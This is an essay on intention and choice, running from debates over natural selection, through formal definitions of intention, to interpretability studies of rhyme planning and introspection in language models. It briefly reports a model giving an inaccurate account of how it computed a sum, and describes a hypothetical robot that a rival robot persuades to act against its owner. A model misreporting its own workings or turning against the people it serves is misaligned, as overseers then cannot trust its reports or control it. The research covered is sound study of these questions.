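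Fodor, who describes himself as an atheist, doesn't conclude that there must be a breeder. He sees little difference between saying that God selects the fittest organisms and saying that Mother Nature does, and he suspects biologists of relying on Mother Nature without admitting it. The later book makes a similar charge, which American Scientist summarises as smuggling a breeder's intentions into nature.

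He also accepts that biologists often explain correctly why some creatures survived and others didn't. He compares their explanations to a historian's. Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for his cavalry, even though no law connects mud with the outcomes of battles. But Fodor wants to give up selection *for* a trait, and writes that "there very likely isn't any such thing."

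If that is right, the heart can't owe its purpose to past selection for pumping, and the chooser claim loses its most natural counterexample. Fodor's argument helps the claim more than Janet's objection does, although he has no interest in defending it.

### Small balls that happen to be green

In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated selection with a toy that holds balls of several sizes and colours above a sieve. The smallest balls are all green, and they are the only green ones. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls fit through the holes, so only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because only size determines whether a ball falls through. A large ball would not fall through even if someone painted it green.

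The sieve has no mind, but it sorts by size and not by colour. Sober explains this in terms of causes. There is selection for a trait if having it causes success in surviving and reproducing. A trait that merely accompanies such a trait becomes more common too, but there is no selection for it.

In a note, Fodor discusses a version of the example in which round red pebbles pass through round holes. He agrees that the machine would let through round pebbles of other colours, and says this follows from how the machine works. But he thinks the machine is a poor model of natural selection, because natural selection involves competition and the machine would treat a single pebble the same way as a large batch.

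This reply seems to concede too much. Fodor had argued that only a mind or a general law of selection could determine which of two traits that occur together is selected for. Yet for the sieve, he accepts that the workings of a particular machine are enough. Predators, food and weather also work in particular ways, which can make one trait matter and not another even without a universal law about that trait. A moth's colour can still be what makes birds overlook it, even though its success depends on how many offspring other moths leave.

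Several philosophers answered Fodor much as Sober did. In the *London Review of Books* letters (2007), Simon Blackburn points out that animals with eyes carry a little extra weight, because eyes contain proteins called crystallins, but it is sight that helps them. If the weight were what helped, we might have evolved without eyes and with pouches of crystallin in our armpits.

Tim Lewens, in the same issue, suggests an experiment with polar bears, whose fur is both white and warm. If some bears were dyed green and survived and reproduced as well as before, that would be evidence of selection for warm fur, with whiteness just coming with it. If the green bears did worse, that would be evidence of selection for whiteness. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar answer to *What Darwin Got Wrong* in 2010. They argued that one of two traits found together can be the cause of reproductive success,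 and that we can ask what would happen if one occurred without the other.

The same account works for Granny. Her preference causes the zinnias that sell well to leave more offspring, so there is selection for selling well. Her mind is part of the zinnias' surroundings, as birds are part of the moths'. What a breeder has in mind may also differ from what causes the selection. Suppose a man wants to breed clever dogs but can't tell which dogs are clever, so he keeps the ones with upright ears because they look alert. He means to select for intelligence, but only dogs with upright ears get to breed, whether or not they are clever, so in Sober's sense there is selection for upright ears.

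"Selected for" can mean what someone aimed at or what caused the success. Fodor is right that nothing in nature is selected for in the first sense, since nobody is aiming at anything. But selection in the second sense explains why hearts exist. An animal would have died if its heart had thumped without pumping, but would have lived if its heart had pumped silently. The heart's purpose can therefore come from selection for pumping, even though nobody chose hearts for that reason, so the chooser claim is false.

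### What is left of Fodor's argument

Lewens admits that his experiment can't settle Fodor's question of whether there was selection for polar bears being white or for their matching their surroundings, because dyeing a bear green changes both. He thinks this doesn't matter, because polar bears match their surroundings by being white. Blackburn thinks we can separate the two by looking at other animals. Mountain hares change colour with the seasons, which suggests that the advantage comes from camouflage, and that whiteness helps only when there is snow.

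Blackburn's answer seems better for bears, since a white bear on dark ground would be easy to see. But some pairs of traits may be impossible to separate, and then we can't ask what would happen if only one were present. This leaves some purposes less definite than we might like. Natural selection still doesn't need a chooser to favor pumping over thumping, because one can occur without the other.

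The frog is a harder case. Experiments could show that frogs snap at both flies and pellets, but only flies feed them. We could then say that snapping at small dark things spread among frogs because it brought them flies. But Fodor also wanted to know what the frog is trying to catch, if it is trying to catch anything. It might be after flies, food, or black dots, and the history of selection fits all of these. This is a good objection to philosophers who hope to read the content of an animal's intentions directly from its evolution. But a frog's tongue can have a purpose even if we can't say exactly what the frog intends.

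It is less clear what Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini wanted to claim. When Samir Okasha criticised their book in the Times Literary Supplement, they protested that he had attributed to them views they explicitly rejected. *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"* (2010), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes their protest. Perhaps they meant only that we can't work out which trait caused a particular success from the general theory of natural selection alone. That seems true, but it is no more worrying than being unable to work out the mass of Mars from Newton's theory of gravity alone. Biologists have to study the animals to find that out, and what they find doesn't depend on anyone having chosen.

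According to Evolving Thoughts' *At last, a proper review of Fodor and Piatelli-Palmerini* (2010), Godfrey-Smith thinks Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini treated selection as an agent, the mistake they had warned against. This fits the third and fourth steps of Fodor's argument. We would expect nature to need to have something in mind only if we already thought of it as a kind of breeder.

### A cactus with a strategy

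Biologists often write as if evolution involved agents. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha tries to say when this is legitimate. In a review of the book, Wilson describes one of Okasha's examples, a cactus whose spines keep animals from eating it. We can think of the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and of its spines as its strategy. Nobody supposes that the cactus literally wants anything or decided to grow spines.

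Okasha thinks it can be reasonable to treat organisms as agents, but that it usually causes confusion to treat natural selection itself as one, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chose the spines.

Organisms are easier to defend as agents than natural selection is. Like agents, many organisms behave in a goal-directed way and respond flexibly to their surroundings, and their traits tend to help them survive and reproduce. Even a cactus, which does very little, has such traits. Natural selection is the fact that some organisms leave more offspring than others because of their traits, and it has no behaviour to compare with an agent's.

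Talk of Mother Nature also suggests that evolution is heading towards ever fitter organisms. Okasha argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect natural selection always to maximise fitness. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Veit agrees that such talk has too often misled people, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

Even for organisms, Okasha adds a condition he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. He compares this to human agency. We make sense of a woman's actions by supposing that her aims are consistent enough for her to do one thing and not another. If half of her were trying to catch a train and the other half to miss it, we could not easily say what she was trying to do.

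Some flowering plants show how the condition can fail. They normally produce both pollen and seeds, but certain genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, prevent them from making pollen. This is called male sterility. A plant usually passes on its mitochondria only through its seeds, so male sterility doesn't reduce the number of copies of these genes that are passed on, and it increases that number if the plant makes more seeds. The plant itself may have fewer descendants. Okasha says that we can treat male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant. The example also counts against the idea of Mother Nature as a chooser, because someone who chose traits for the good of the plant would not have chosen this one.

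Wilson thinks Okasha makes the condition of unity of purpose too strict. If it required every trait to serve the same goal, perhaps no organism would meet it, since conflicts between genes are common. If unity can come in degrees, we could still treat the plant as an agent and say that it tolerates its mitochondria. People often have conflicting aims too, and we still regard them as agents.

Wilson is right that unity is a matter of degree, but it still seems useful to say where it is missing. Saying that the plant tolerates male sterility describes the situation but doesn't explain why the trait spread. An explanation has to include how mitochondria pass from one plant to the next.

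### Cheats in a beaker

Veit defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as making a choice in order to achieve a goal. On this definition, someone who explains the cactus's spines as a strategy is modelling the cactus as choosing. Dennett would regard this as applying the intentional stance to biology, and he thinks it works well. But Godfrey-Smith worries that once we start looking for agents with hidden agendas, we find it hard to stop. He borrows Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to explain every outcome of evolution by reasons, plots and strategies.

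Godfrey-Smith also thinks this way of speaking can distort the theory. If we describe a long process as an agent's pursuit of a goal, the agent has to last long enough to reach it. Animals don't last for thousands of generations, but genes do, as copies, so genes can seem to be the real agents in evolution. He replies that evolution doesn't require anything to last, only a succession of new organisms that resemble earlier ones in some ways and differ in others.

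Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists misled by such language. Veit offers one from experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When these bacteria grow in a beaker, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making the glue takes resources. Other mutants, which biologists call cheats, then appear in the mat. They use the oxygen but don't make glue, and as they multiply, the mat falls apart.

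Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats could also be useful. They can leave the mat before it collapses, so they might start new mats elsewhere, much as seeds start new plants. Katrin Hammerschmidt and her colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by comparing two life cycles, one that used the cheats and one that eliminated them. Groups did better in the first.

Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see, because a cheat sounds like someone the group ought to get rid of. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling the two kinds of bacteria producers and non-producers. This is sensible, but the example is weaker evidence against agential thinking than Veit suggests. Rainey and Kerr had the idea even though they used the word. The problem also seems to be more the blame implied by "cheat" than thinking of bacteria as agents. A biologist who asked how a mat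 could reproduce if it wanted to might have thought of the cheats sooner. Veit himself allows that the mistake may have been calling these bacteria cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents.

The evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that Okasha pays too little attention to how biologists use the concept of an agent. All models contain things that don't exist, such as perfectly straight lines. Biologists accept models of rabbit populations that include fractions of a rabbit. Gardner thinks we should likewise judge the concept by whether it helps scientists find testable hypotheses.

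He gives two reasons to think that it does. First, biologists often predict a trait by working out which version would be best, and "best" has to mean best for someone with some goal, even if the organism's actual trait falls short of the ideal. Second, people are good at reasoning about agents. They solve some logical problems much more easily when the problem is about someone with a goal than when it is abstract.

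Gardner is flexible about which agent to choose. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can treat the cell as an agent or treat its action as part of the whole body's response to infection. He considers both approaches valid if they give the same prediction. Okasha answers that biologists' frequent use of agential thinking doesn't prove that it helps them, and Veit adds that people may find it attractive whether or not it explains anything. These warnings are fair, but they don't show that Gardner's method fails when its predictions are correct.

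Even if biologists could always predict an organism's traits by asking which ones it would choose, that would not show that organisms choose their traits. Physicists can correctly predict the path of a ray of light from air into water by asking which route would take the least time, although the light never considers another route. Similarly, a biologist can correctly predict how many spines a cactus will have by asking how many it would choose, even if the cactus made no choice.

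## A delivery robot with two options: defining intention by what else could be done

An engineer can build options and a goal into a delivery robot, whereas a biologist who asks how many spines a cactus would choose has to supply both herself. Suppose the robot can either carry a parcel across town or stay where it is. Its program adds 10 to the score of any plan that delivers the parcel and subtracts 2 for the trip. The robot will break a vase on the way, but the program counts this as neither good nor bad. Going therefore scores 8 and staying scores 0, so the robot goes.

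*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether the robot intended to deliver the parcel and whether it intended to break the vase. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been going to happen anyway. If the parcel were going to arrive anyway, staying would be worth 10 and going only 8, so the robot would have stayed. It therefore intended the delivery. If the vase were going to break anyway, staying would still be worth 0 and the robot would still have gone. It therefore didn't intend the breakage, just as Bratman's Strategic Bomber didn't intend the deaths he foresaw.

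This is one of several proposals. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes reaching consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and cites a well-known textbook in which Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell".

### The calculation

Let *a* be the act the agent performs and *a′* some other act. The reference set, REF(*a*), contains the acts with which we compare *a*. The agent may be unsure of its circumstances, so let *s* be one way things might be, and Pr(*s*) the probability the agent gives it. The utility *u* is a number for how good the result is from the agent's point of view. Finally, let *O* be one or more features of the result, such as whether the parcel arrives, and let *O<sub>a</sub>* be the way those features would turn out if the agent did *a*. The main condition for intending to affect *O* by doing *a* is

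Σ Pr(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*s*) *u*(*a′*, *O* = *O<sub>a</sub>*, *s*)

The sums run over all the ways things might be, and "max" picks the best act in the reference set. The left side is what the agent can expect from the act it performs. The right side is the most it could expect from another act if the features in *O* were guaranteed to turn out as *a* would have made them. If the right side is at least as large, the agent has no further reason to do *a* once those outcomes are guaranteed.

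For the robot, *a* is going, and staying is the only act in the reference set.

| What we guarantee | Going | Staying | Is staying at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | No |
| The parcel arrives | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The vase breaks | 8 | 0 | No |
| Both | 8 | 10 | Yes |

The last row shows why the definition needs a second condition. Guaranteeing both results makes staying better, but guaranteeing the parcel alone would do the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require that no smaller set of features would be enough, which excludes the vase. Their definition still allows an agent to have several aims at once. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. Guaranteeing one death would not stop him, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends both.

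So far, the test identifies what an agent intends to affect, but not which result it intends. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. The 2018 definition therefore adds that the agent intends only the best result it considers possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find that this last step goes wrong. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, but can't cause this to happen. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce. Their definition compares whole policies, which are rules for what to do in each circumstance, and guarantees a result only in the circumstances where the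 agent's policy makes the difference.

Suppose that on one day in four the shop also sends the robot's order by van, and the robot can't tell which days these are. Going is still worth 8, and staying is now worth 2.5 on average. If we guarantee delivery on the days without a van, staying rises to 10 and becomes the better policy. Guaranteeing it on the van's days adds nothing, because the order arrives then anyway. So on this definition, the robot intentionally causes the delivery only on days without a van, though it makes the same trip for the same reason every day. It makes sense to say that the robot doesn't intentionally cause a delivery that would have happened without it, but it would be odd to conclude that it sets out with a different intention, or with none, on the van's days.

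### A robot on a rail

If the robot ran on a rail and could not stay, the reference set would contain nothing to compare with going, so going would not count as intentional under the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say explicitly that a person can intend an act only if at least two acts were possible. Their example is a person with epilepsy, who doesn't intend to have a seizure. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

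The definitions assume that agents have alternatives, so they give no reason to believe the alternatives claim, that whoever intends something could have done or intended otherwise, even though they look like support for it. In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about determinism and free will and say that they implicitly assume agents always have choices.

The requirement of two possible acts also solves a technical problem. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework, an agent intends an act if no other possible act has a higher expected utility. When only one act is possible, it always meets this condition, so without the extra requirement a seizure would count as intended. But the more basic reason nobody intends a seizure is that the person's beliefs and desires don't produce it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat Davidson's climber the same way, arguing that he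 had no alternative by the time he let go of the rope, but it seems enough to say that he had lost control of his hands.

Other definitions don't require alternatives. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses one from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Under this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Suppose the delivery robot has a hidden motor that would have driven it across town if its program had selected staying. The program selects going, so the motor never starts. If the robot has wants and beliefs at all, it meets Duff's conditions, even though it would have crossed town either way.

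The result of the 2018 test in this case depends on which acts we put in the reference set. If we include only what the robot could really have done, the set is empty. But the probabilities and utilities in the test describe the agent's own view of its situation, so it seems natural to take the options from there too. The robot's program represents staying as possible and gives it a score of 0. We can then compare the two acts as before, and on this test the robot intended the delivery.

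The test therefore seems to require that the agent believes it has options, whether or not it does. By this test, Locke's man in the locked room intends to stay only if he doesn't know about the lock, which is a plausible result.

The same reading helps with a version of Frankfurt's case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. Jones poisons Smith's drink. If he had not, Black would have given him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith. They say that Jones intended to kill Smith even if Black was certain to succeed, though Jones is then not to blame for Smith's death in their technical sense. This is consistent with their definition only if Jones is unaware of that certainty. If he were sure that Smith would die anyway, and cared only about whether Smith dies, poisoning the drink would be no better for him than leaving it alone. By their test, he would then not have intended to affect whether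 Smith dies.

So the definition supports at most a weaker claim, that whoever intends a result must believe it depends on what he does. Even this claim may be too strong. When Mele unlocks his office door, it does not occur to him to do anything else. We can say that he would not turn the key if the door were about to open by itself, which shows that he turned it in order to open the door. But we supplied that alternative, and he need not have thought of it.

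The test doesn't require an open future either. In the framework that Ward and colleagues use, policies are deterministic, so the same information always leads to the same act. An engineer can make the robot act randomly by including a random number in its information, but the definition of intention doesn't require this. With the numbers above, the robot will go every time. Staying is an option only in the sense that the program would have selected it if the scores had been different, which is the conditional sense that Edwards and Moore gave to "could have done otherwise".

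### Compared with what?

Because the test is a comparison, changing the reference set can change what the agent intends. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing her at 3, pleasing them at 2 and working at −1. He takes the first job, which totals 7. If we compare it with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. But if we compare it with the second job, he intended only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

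It would be strange if the man stopped intending to earn money because someone else compared his job with a different one. The calculation seems to help explain both why he works at all and why he took this job rather than the other. A man who chose between the jobs can give both reasons. Someone who took the only job in town can still intend to earn the money, even though he can explain only why he works.

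The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright based his theory of action on a comparison that doesn't require a second option in this sense. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) explains that he compared what happens when an agent acts with what happens when the agent does not interfere with nature. We can make this comparison even for the robot on the rail, since the parcel would not have moved without it. The comparison shows what difference the robot made, but not whether it had a choice.

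### Does a thermostat intend a warm room?

A thermostat can turn the heating on or leave it off, so it is easy to give it a reference set of actions, but it lacks the definition's other inputs. It assigns no probabilities and has no model of how the heating affects the room, so it can't represent the possibility that the room will warm up anyway. Its setting isn't a utility either, because it determines when the heating comes on but not how much a warm room is worth compared with the fuel.

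We could supply the numbers ourselves, say 10 for a warm room and 2 for fuel, and by the test, the thermostat would count as having turned on the heating in order to warm the room. But something that had those preferences and knew the sun was about to warm the room would wait. An ordinary thermostat would still turn the heating on, because it responds only to the present temperature.

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which an observer can apply without knowing the agent's beliefs or utilities. If the observer guarantees an outcome and the system then changes its policy, the system "behaviourally intends" that outcome. They acknowledge that this covers a very broad range of systems. If someone keeps a room warm with a stove, a thermostat leaves the heating off. Strictly, this is not a change of policy, because the thermostat still follows the rule of heating the room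 when it is cold. But when Ward and colleagues test the definition on GPT-4, a language model, they count an answer with a different meaning as a change of policy. By that standard, the thermostat would also count as changing its policy, and so would behaviourally intend a warm room.

They justify the behavioural definition by proving that it agrees with the original one for any agent that meets two conditions. The agent must do the best thing, by some measure, however we alter its surroundings, and it must change its policy only if it gains by doing so. A thermostat fails the first condition if the measure is whether the room is warm, because it will leave the room cold if someone puts a candle under the sensor.

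The behavioural test is more informative for programs that learn. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right. Researchers trained a program on such levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it, but the program kept running to the right-hand end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did not head for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

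### Whose goal is it?

The first CoinRun program didn't get the goal its makers wanted. One could say that it was just a failed tool, and that only its makers had a real goal. On this view, the delivery robot has no goal of its own either, because the courier company wants the parcel delivered and the robot's 10 points only serve that purpose.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does assess intent by an algorithm's design, although it takes its definition of intent from Ward and colleagues and calls that definition behavioural rather than mentalistic. An outcome is intentional if the algorithm was built the way it was in order to cause that outcome. By this standard, getting the coin was intentional even in the case of the program that ran past it, but that intention seems to belong to the program's designers.

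The American philosopher John Searle gave this objection a more general form. The word "fragile" on a parcel is about the contents only because people use it to express a thought about them. Searle calls this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original, or intrinsic, intentionality of the thought itself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the meaning of language rests on the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. Jafarov's (2019) dissertation on Searle also discusses "as if" intentionality, which we attribute when we speak as though something had a mind, for example by saying that a lawn is thirsty.

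An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and can read it. If someone puts the text on a computer that answers typed questions, the computer may seem to understand them, but Searle would say that it still has only derived intentionality. He would presumably say the same about the robot, because its 10 points are about deliveries only in the sense that its engineers use the number that way. An intention has to be about what the agent intends, so the robot would then have no intentions of its own.

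### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett has long denied that anyone has original intentionality, and he answered Searle and several others in an essay that he first circulated in 1986. The essay begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and it releases a drink. Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, and we say that the machine has made a mistake. This counts as a mistake only because the machine's builders and owners want it to detect quarters, not because of anything inside the machine.

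Dennett then imagines that someone takes the machine, unchanged, to Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard machine can't tell the two apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked the machine because it can recognise quarter-balboas, the machine is right to accept them and makes a mistake if it accepts a US quarter. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, though the owners may soon find a use for it.

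Searle could agree with this, because he already thinks machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett reports that when he brought up such a machine in a discussion, Fodor dismissed it as irrelevant for this reason. But Dennett thinks people's intentionality is derived too. In his view, what our thoughts are about depends on what our brains are for, and where this is indefinite, there is no further fact about what we really mean.

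### A robot that guards a sleeper

To support this, Dennett asks you to suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can survive until 2401 only by hibernating in a capsule, which will need energy and protection for over 400 years. You could build it a fixed shelter in a good spot, but someone might decide to put a road there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

You will be asleep, so you can't steer the robot. It has to find energy, notice danger and make plans as circumstances change. Other people may have built similar robots, so it has to work out when to compete with them and when to cooperate. It will set itself goals you never thought of, and some may take a century. It might act against your interests, for example because another robot has persuaded it to.

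Searle and those who agree with him hold that this robot only acts as if it were planning and deciding, because you built it to protect you. Dennett points out that Richard Dawkins describes living things in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection has produced because they preserve genes. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it was designed to serve something else, then ours are derived too. If we can still really intend things, then being designed for a purpose is no reason to deny that the robot can.

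### Can purposes come from something that has none?

A defender of Searle can reply that intentionality can be derived only from something that already has it. The word on the parcel gets its meaning from someone's thoughts, and the robot gets its goal from a person who wants to survive. But genes have no desires and natural selection has no thoughts, so neither has any intentionality to pass on. Natural selection can explain how creatures with purposes came to exist without being the source of those purposes in the way that an engineer is the source of a robot's.

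Dennett expects this reply and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that derivation has to stop somewhere, and that a process that represents nothing is a better stopping point than minds whose power to represent we can't explain. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he later defends a similar thought against an 1868 critic who found it absurd that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how.

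It seems right that purposes can arise without a mind, and this fits the earlier conclusion that the heart's purpose comes from selection without a chooser. But "derived" means two different things here. A courier company has a goal that it gives to its robot, whereas natural selection has no goal to give. So Dennett's comparison doesn't show that our purposes are borrowed the way the word on the parcel borrows its meaning. It does show that a creature's purpose can be its own even though its design came from elsewhere, which is enough to answer anyone who denies that the robot has goals merely because someone built it.

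Fred Dretske accepted that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but only by learning. A new robot would have only the functions its engineers assigned, whereas one that had learned from its surroundings might have states with a meaning of their own. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, so it is unclear when the meaning becomes fixed. Dennett adds that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give meaning to a robot's states, selection should be able to give meaning to inherited ones.

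Another answer appeals to self-knowledge. Saul Kripke, in a book on Wittgenstein, raises the idea that a person knows directly what he means by "plus" and doesn't have to form a hypothesis about it. Similarly, a woman who intends to leave on Friday doesn't have to ask what natural selection built her brain to do. Dennett replies that the sleeper's robot could also report its own states confidently, and that such reports can't reveal a deeper fact that isn't there. Still, the woman seems to know quite well that she intends to leave and not to stay, even if it is unclear exactly what some of her other thoughts are about.

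In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett discusses Dennett's idea that intentionality depends on a stance we are free to adopt or not. This freedom seems reasonable for the coin machine, because nothing in the machine supports one interpretation over the other.

It is less reasonable for the delivery robot. Suppose that a rival of the vase's owner buys the courier company and keeps sending the robot out because its trips break vases. Breaking vases is now the robot's purpose, just as detecting quarter-balboas became the purpose of the machine in Panama. But the program still gives 10 points for a delivery and none for a broken vase, and the robot would still stay at home if the parcel were going to arrive without it. The rival's purpose explains why he keeps the robot, but we have to mention the parcel to explain why it goes out this morning.

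## A language model planning a rhyme: whether artificial agents intend or choose

We know the delivery robot's goal because an engineer wrote the number 10 into its program, but nobody writes such a number into a language model. Its makers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If anything inside it works like an intention, researchers have to look for it among billions of numbers produced by training.

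### A rabbit at the end of the line

A rhyming poem is a good place to look for planning, because its writer has to end the line on a suitable word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, writes rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued: "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

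The researchers found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to write any sensible line and select a rhyming word only when it got to the end.

They found these representations using a simplified copy of the model, in which 30 million "features" replace part of the original. Each feature becomes active in response to something that people can often recognise, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers then altered the corresponding activity in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and activated "green", the ending changed again, but only if they did this at the line break. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems,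 and the model ended its line with the activated word 70% of the time. For example, the model had followed a line about the moon's gentle light with one ending in "night", but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The clearest sign of planning is the word "like" in the rabbit line. The "rabbit" features helped produce it three words before the end, because a comparison is one way to reach the word "rabbit". In Bratman's theory, an intention leads a person to work out how to achieve it, and here the model's representation of the ending affects the words that lead up to it.

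The model may not have settled on "rabbit" at the line break, since "habit" is active there too. But two words being active does not mean the model is comparing them. It may produce "rabbit" only because that word's activity was stronger, just as a hesitating cat might act on the stronger of two drives. This looks more like a short plan than a choice. To call it a choice, we would want evidence that the model weighs the two words against some purpose, such as making sense of the carrot.

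Such planning may also be uncommon. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed them in the rest or because the model does not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked.

### Carrying a rhyme without using it

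Later work shows why it matters that the earlier researchers altered the representations as well as finding them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers on three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. The classifiers worked well in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In every other model, the replacement made almost no difference, and the model kept relying on the last word of the first line, such as "fright".

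An intention guides what someone does, so information that a model carries but does not use can't be an intention. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows only that the model had fixed the sound of the ending. A poet can intend to rhyme with "fright" before she has chosen between "night" and "light".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a model as planning only if an internal representation both causes a particular later word or idea and shapes the preceding text to fit it. In some Qwen-3 models, a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the Plan?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by altering internal activity. Many models therefore seem to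 use information about a rhyme to guide their writing, but far fewer seem to prepare the line for a particular word.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

People can usually distinguish what they meant to say from what slipped out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's models can make a similar distinction.

1. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind.
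2. The experimenter fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically answers that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter runs the conversation again, but adds a pattern of activity that represents bread to the model's internal states before the answer. The model is now more likely to say that it meant the word.

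Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and smaller or absent in others. Planting the concept after the answer did not have a similar effect, and planting an unrelated concept did not explain the result. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case planting the concept had merely changed what the model seemed to be reading.

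The model did not intend to say "bread", since the experimenter supplied both the word and the concept. The experiment shows that the model's answer about what it meant depends partly on its state before the word appeared, not just on whether the word suits the sentence. The case resembles that of Desmurget's patients, who reported desires produced by electrical stimulation, except that the model also accepted the word as its own. In one published conversation, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind and then backed away from it.

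Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks and explains the earlier state as the model's prediction of its next output. A person can predict an action without intending it, as when a woman at a concert expects to cough but intends not to. Prediction and intention are closer in a language model, because the model's prediction of what the assistant will say next determines what it does say. But predicting one word doesn't show that the model has settled on a plan beyond that word. The experiment also doesn't show a choice, because it gives no sign that the model compared "bread" with other words.

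In a separate experiment, Lindsey planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and the standard models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also found no false alarms, and reports that models detect injected concepts best in the role of the trained assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with open models and found that they can often detect that something is odd without identifying it, and then guess common words such as "apple". This is a reason for caution about what models report, but it doesn't fully explain the "bread" result, because that result depended on the planted concept matching the word.

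Models can also give wrong explanations of how they reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. In fact, one pathway in the model had roughly estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. So we can't apply Anscombe's test for intentional action to a model just by asking it why it did something. People sometimes explain their choices wrongly too, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they picked the right-most item.

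### A food chosen before the first word

A planned rhyme covers one line. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for plans that cover a whole answer. They asked a model to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting, and collected 50 answers. They did the same for seven other subjects, including sports, inventions and philosophers. The version trained as an assistant kept returning to a few topics, while the version without this training covered many more. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant commits to a topic before its first word.

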